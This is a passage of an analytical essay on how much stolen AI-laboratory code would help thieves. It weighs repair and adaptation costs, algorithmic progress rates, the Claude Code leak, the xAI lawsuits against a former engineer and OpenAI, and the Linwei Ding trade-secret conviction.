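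Running the code takes somewhat more understanding. If the thieves also have the model's weights and suitable GPUs, an experienced team could very probably get it running, since serving software does much the same job at every laboratory. They would be less likely to succeed at training a new model. Laboratories usually keep the training text separately from the code, so the thieves would have to supply their own and would get a different model. The stolen code may also lack parts that the program needs, as Netscape's published code did.

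Anyone who runs the code for long will have to repair it. Open-source developers have often taken over small programs and fixed their faults after the authors left, and coding agents are good at tracing a crash to its cause, so ordinary repairs shouldn't delay a capable team for long. Silent faults in training code, like the one in SmolLM3's, would be much more trouble for a team that doesn't know what the authors had already tested.

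Few thieves have the same machines as the owner, so many would have to modify the code before they could train anything with it. Mockus found at Avaya that even successors inside the company that owns a program have a much harder time with large products than with small ones. AI agents translated Bun quickly, but they had its creator's guidance and a thorough set of tests. A skilled team could probably adapt a stolen training system eventually. This could plausibly take anywhere from weeks to more than a year, but no study supports a precise estimate.

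Extending the code to a new generation of models is the most demanding use. The team would need to know which settings suited only the last model's size, which ideas had already failed, and which early signs of trouble to take seriously. Strangers extended Doom, but that was an easy case. Nobody has publicly documented strangers extending a leading laboratory's training system, so any judgment about whether they could is largely a guess.

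A capable thief might not want to build on the stolen code. A rival laboratory already has a training system that its own engineers understand, and it would usually do better to add the stolen ideas to that system. An organization without such a system has more reason to build on the stolen code, but it probably has fewer people who could.

### What makes a copy easier to use

Staff at a rival laboratory have part of the stolen program's theory even before seeing the program. They have read the same papers, worked with the same public software and trained similar models, so they understand what most of the code is for. They lack knowledge that only the owner has, such as why a particular run skipped 250 batches.

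The most valuable part of a stolen codebase may be very small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Participants in their workshop said that someone could give away an insight like this in a conversation at a party. A thief who gets one has to understand only a single technique and doesn't need to revive the program it came from.

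Dean (2025) tries to measure the size of such secrets in *Security Forecast*, which accompanies AI 2027, a fictional scenario of how AI might develop. The forecast treats a laboratory's secrets as insecure if an attacker can get one kilobyte a month out of that month's ten most important kilobytes. One kilobyte is about 170 words, and ten would fill three or four pages.

This measure assumes that somebody has ranked the information by usefulness. The laboratory's researchers could do that fairly well, but a stranger with only the code would find it hard.

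Documents and messages could help a stranger use the stolen code, and they may contain the reasons the code leaves out. If the thieves took these as well, the laboratory would lose much of the protection it gets from leaving those reasons out of the code. A laboratory that knows only that someone copied its code should therefore find out what else that person could read.

A former employee can supply some of the same knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees and consistently ranked human sources as the most serious kind of threat. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at a leading American company have broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Someone like that could show a new team which lines matter, much as group A did for group B in Naur's compiler case.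 Hiring such a person is usually legal, as long as they don't bring or disclose their former employer's secrets.

Coding agents make it easier to work out what unfamiliar code does and adapt it to other machines. They can't recover the reasons behind the code if nobody recorded them, but a thief who only wants the code to run may not need them.

### What makes it harder

A laboratory writes much of its software for its own machines. The code may depend on a particular kind of chip, the network between the chips, and internal services that exist nowhere else. Its configuration files name datasets the thieves don't have. They would have to replace all of these, and each replacement would mean changing a program they don't yet understand.

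A rival with stolen code would also need a great deal of hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing. That figure left out all the earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures measure different things, since a company uses its hardware for many purposes, but they suggest that a final run can be a small part of the cost of developing a model. Stolen code could save a rival many of the experiments, because the files contain the settings that worked best, but the rival would still have to pay for the machines.

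Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the machines, data or engineers to use an insight might still sell it to somebody who has them. So a laboratory can't assume a theft is harmless just because the thief can't use the files.

Not knowing why the settings were chosen also slows a thief down. This probably matters least to someone reading the code for ideas and most to someone who wants to train a larger model than the owner did.

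### How fast a copy goes out of date

While a new team is learning the code, the owner goes on improving it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Suppose that a team takes twelve months to master a stolen codebase:

```
2^(12/8) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8
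```

At the end of the year, the team needs about 2.8 times as much computing as someone with the newest methods to train an equally good model. If the newest methods take 10 million GPU-hours, the stolen ones take about 28 million.

A rich thief could afford this. According to the same report, the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer's training computing grows by a factor of 2.8 in a little under eight months.

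The more useful comparison is with what the thief would have had without the theft. Suppose that a rival's own methods are some months behind the owner's and would have stayed that far behind. After a year, the computing each option needs, relative to the newest methods, is:

| How far behind the rival is | With its own methods | With the stolen methods |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
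| 12 months | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |

A rival six months behind would have done better to ignore the stolen program and keep working on its own. Under these assumptions, mastering the whole codebase helps only if it takes less time than the rival's lag. Dean put Chinese developers about six months behind American ones in 2025, so they would have had to master a stolen codebase in less than six months to benefit. If a rival instead takes a single idea and can test and adopt it within a month, the idea is only a month old when the rival starts using it.

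The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. The halving time comes from a period that ended in 2023, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since. A year's delay means a factor of four if methods now improve twofold every six months, but a factor of two if that improvement takes a year. The calculation also assumes that the copy is up to date when the thieves get it and that the owner improves at the same rate as the field.

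The factor of 2.8 probably overstates the handicap of a rival that already does research. Many of the improvements between 2012 and 2023 came from published work, which anyone could adopt, and no working laboratory would stop learning for a year while it studied someone else's code. But the factor may also understate the handicap, because it measures only the extra computing needed to match performance that both sets of methods can reach. Some new abilities may depend on methods that the stolen code doesn't contain, and no affordable amount of extra computing would then make up for the missing methods.

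Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. An insight can lose its value when something better replaces it or when competitors discover it themselves. An average halving time therefore can't predict how long the few lines a thief cares about will stay valuable.

### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code leaked, and a rewrite followed. Claude Code is a program that lets developers use Anthropic's models as coding agents. It sends their requests to a model running on Anthropic's computers and carries out the model's commands on the developers' own computers. The leak exposed this product interface, not the code that trains the models.

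The rewrite therefore shows little about what a stolen training system would be worth. Anyone could already install Claude Code and watch how it behaved, and its users were programmers who understood exactly what it was for. Doom's new developers had much the same advantages. Outsiders can't see most of what a training system does, and they have no working original to compare a copy with.

The leak may still have helped competitors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the software around a model among their algorithmic insights because, when it is good, it can improve what the model does without retraining. A competitor could take ideas from such code and use them with its own model almost immediately.

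### xAI's claims against a former engineer and OpenAI

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued a former engineer in August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he was one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to parts of its entire technology. xAI alleges that he copied confidential material from his work laptop to his own storage three days before he resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and that he later admitted it. It also says the material could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". A company suing over a theft has every reason to put the value high, so this isn't a neutral estimate.

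In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its material. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff in the meantime. Lin was evidently concerned with what he might say as well as with the files. Deleting the files wouldn't remove what he remembered. OpenAI later withdrew its job offer to him, according to Courthouse News.

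xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, which Lin dismissed in February 2026. Judges at that stage assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes her as writing that two engineers had moved xAI's source code to their personal devices. But she saw no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do so. She also wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation", as Courthouse News reports.

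xAI amended its complaint, and on June 15, 2026 Lin dismissed it again, this time without permission to try once more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew the man might have disclosed anything confidential.

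These rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and don't decide xAI's case against the engineer. They also don't address the code's value, because the suit ended before anyone had to prove what OpenAI could have done with it.

### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information. According to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, the judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved a required part of those charges, but he upheld the trade secret convictions. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to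 a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

The trial evidence included more than 100 documents about the technology of Google's AI supercomputers, so Ding mainly stole explanations. He had also founded a company in China, and prosecutors said its papers showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). If prosecutors read those plans correctly, Ding thought the documents would help with the lack of the owner's machines, one of the main obstacles for anyone who steals AI code.

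Whether he was right is unknown. His lawyer said in closing arguments that for months Ding had apparently intended to do things that he "never actually did", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The prosecutors could win without showing that the secrets had worked for him. The jury found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, according to a later motion by Ding's lawyers, summarized in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret case* (2026). Many confidential pages may therefore contain only a few legally recognized trade secrets, though an unproved secret could still be useful to a competitor.

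### Why courts seldom find out what stolen code enabled

In an analysis for the law firm Beck Reed Riden, Sarah Tishler considers how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used its code if the case had continued. Nobody can look at a finished model and tell which file influenced which ability, and even the model's developers don't fully understand how it works. Plaintiffs in other software cases have relied on signs they could see from outside.

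In one of her examples, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and head of hardware of copying its source code and founding a rival, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after the former employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front center of the roof, as WeRide did, whereas most competitors put it elsewhere. A California court found this convincing enough to grant a preliminary injunction in 2019, which is not a final judgment.

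If the expert was right, people who knew the program and had its code could get it working again very quickly. This is little evidence of what strangers could do, because the people accused had helped run the company that wrote the code.

In another case, the design-software company Autodesk alleged that a competitor's products had the same oddities and bugs as its own. The court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the allegation was true. Identical bugs would suggest that someone had copied code without understanding all of it, and that the copy was still good enough to sell.

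Such signs are harder to find in AI. Laboratories often release better models, so a sudden improvement might come from theft or from ordinary research. A stolen data-filtering method also wouldn't leave a sign as obvious as a radar on a roof. A laboratory may know exactly which files were stolen but never learn how much the theft harmed it.

### Comparing code with weights and people

No case settles what stolen code is worth, so estimates rest mostly on judgment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the potential value high. They argue that some insights are strategically more valuable than any single model, because an insight can help its owner build many models. They also say that theft could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. But they don't try to measure the effect of any particular theft, and they accept that it depends heavily on what the thief already has.

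Dean thinks secrets are much easier to steal than weights, partly because they take up so little space. The forecast compares one kilobyte of secrets a month with two terabytes of weights and says the secrets need about a million times less bandwidth, though those figures give a ratio of two billion. Either way, a laboratory can't rely on limiting how much data leaves its network to protect its best ideas.

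Yet in Dean's scenario, the theft that most helps China catch up is of weights. China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027, significantly narrowing the American lead. This fits the view that weights are worth more in the short run, because a thief can use a finished model immediately, without rebuilding a theory. However, the scenario is a forecast from April 2025, and Dean calls many of its predictions highly uncertain.

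Naur's argument leads to a much lower estimate, because the thieves have the program text without the theory. A skeptic could add that the owner's methods will keep improving, and that anyone able to use the code well could have built something similar. These arguments are quite convincing if the thieves want to maintain and extend the code as a working system, but much less so if they want ideas from it, since a reader can take an idea from a program without rebuilding the theory behind it.

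An engineer who joins a rival can explain why a short insight works, but the rival can get a whole training system only from a copy of the code. The system also takes a new team longest to master, so much of its value may be gone by the time they understand it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting the short insights is compartmentalization, or dividing up know-how so that few people have all of it. They acknowledge that this is hard in AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas. Compartmentalization also means that fewer of the laboratory's staff hold the theory of the whole system. A thief therefore learns less from any one employee, but the laboratory loses more when one of the few who understand the whole system leaves.
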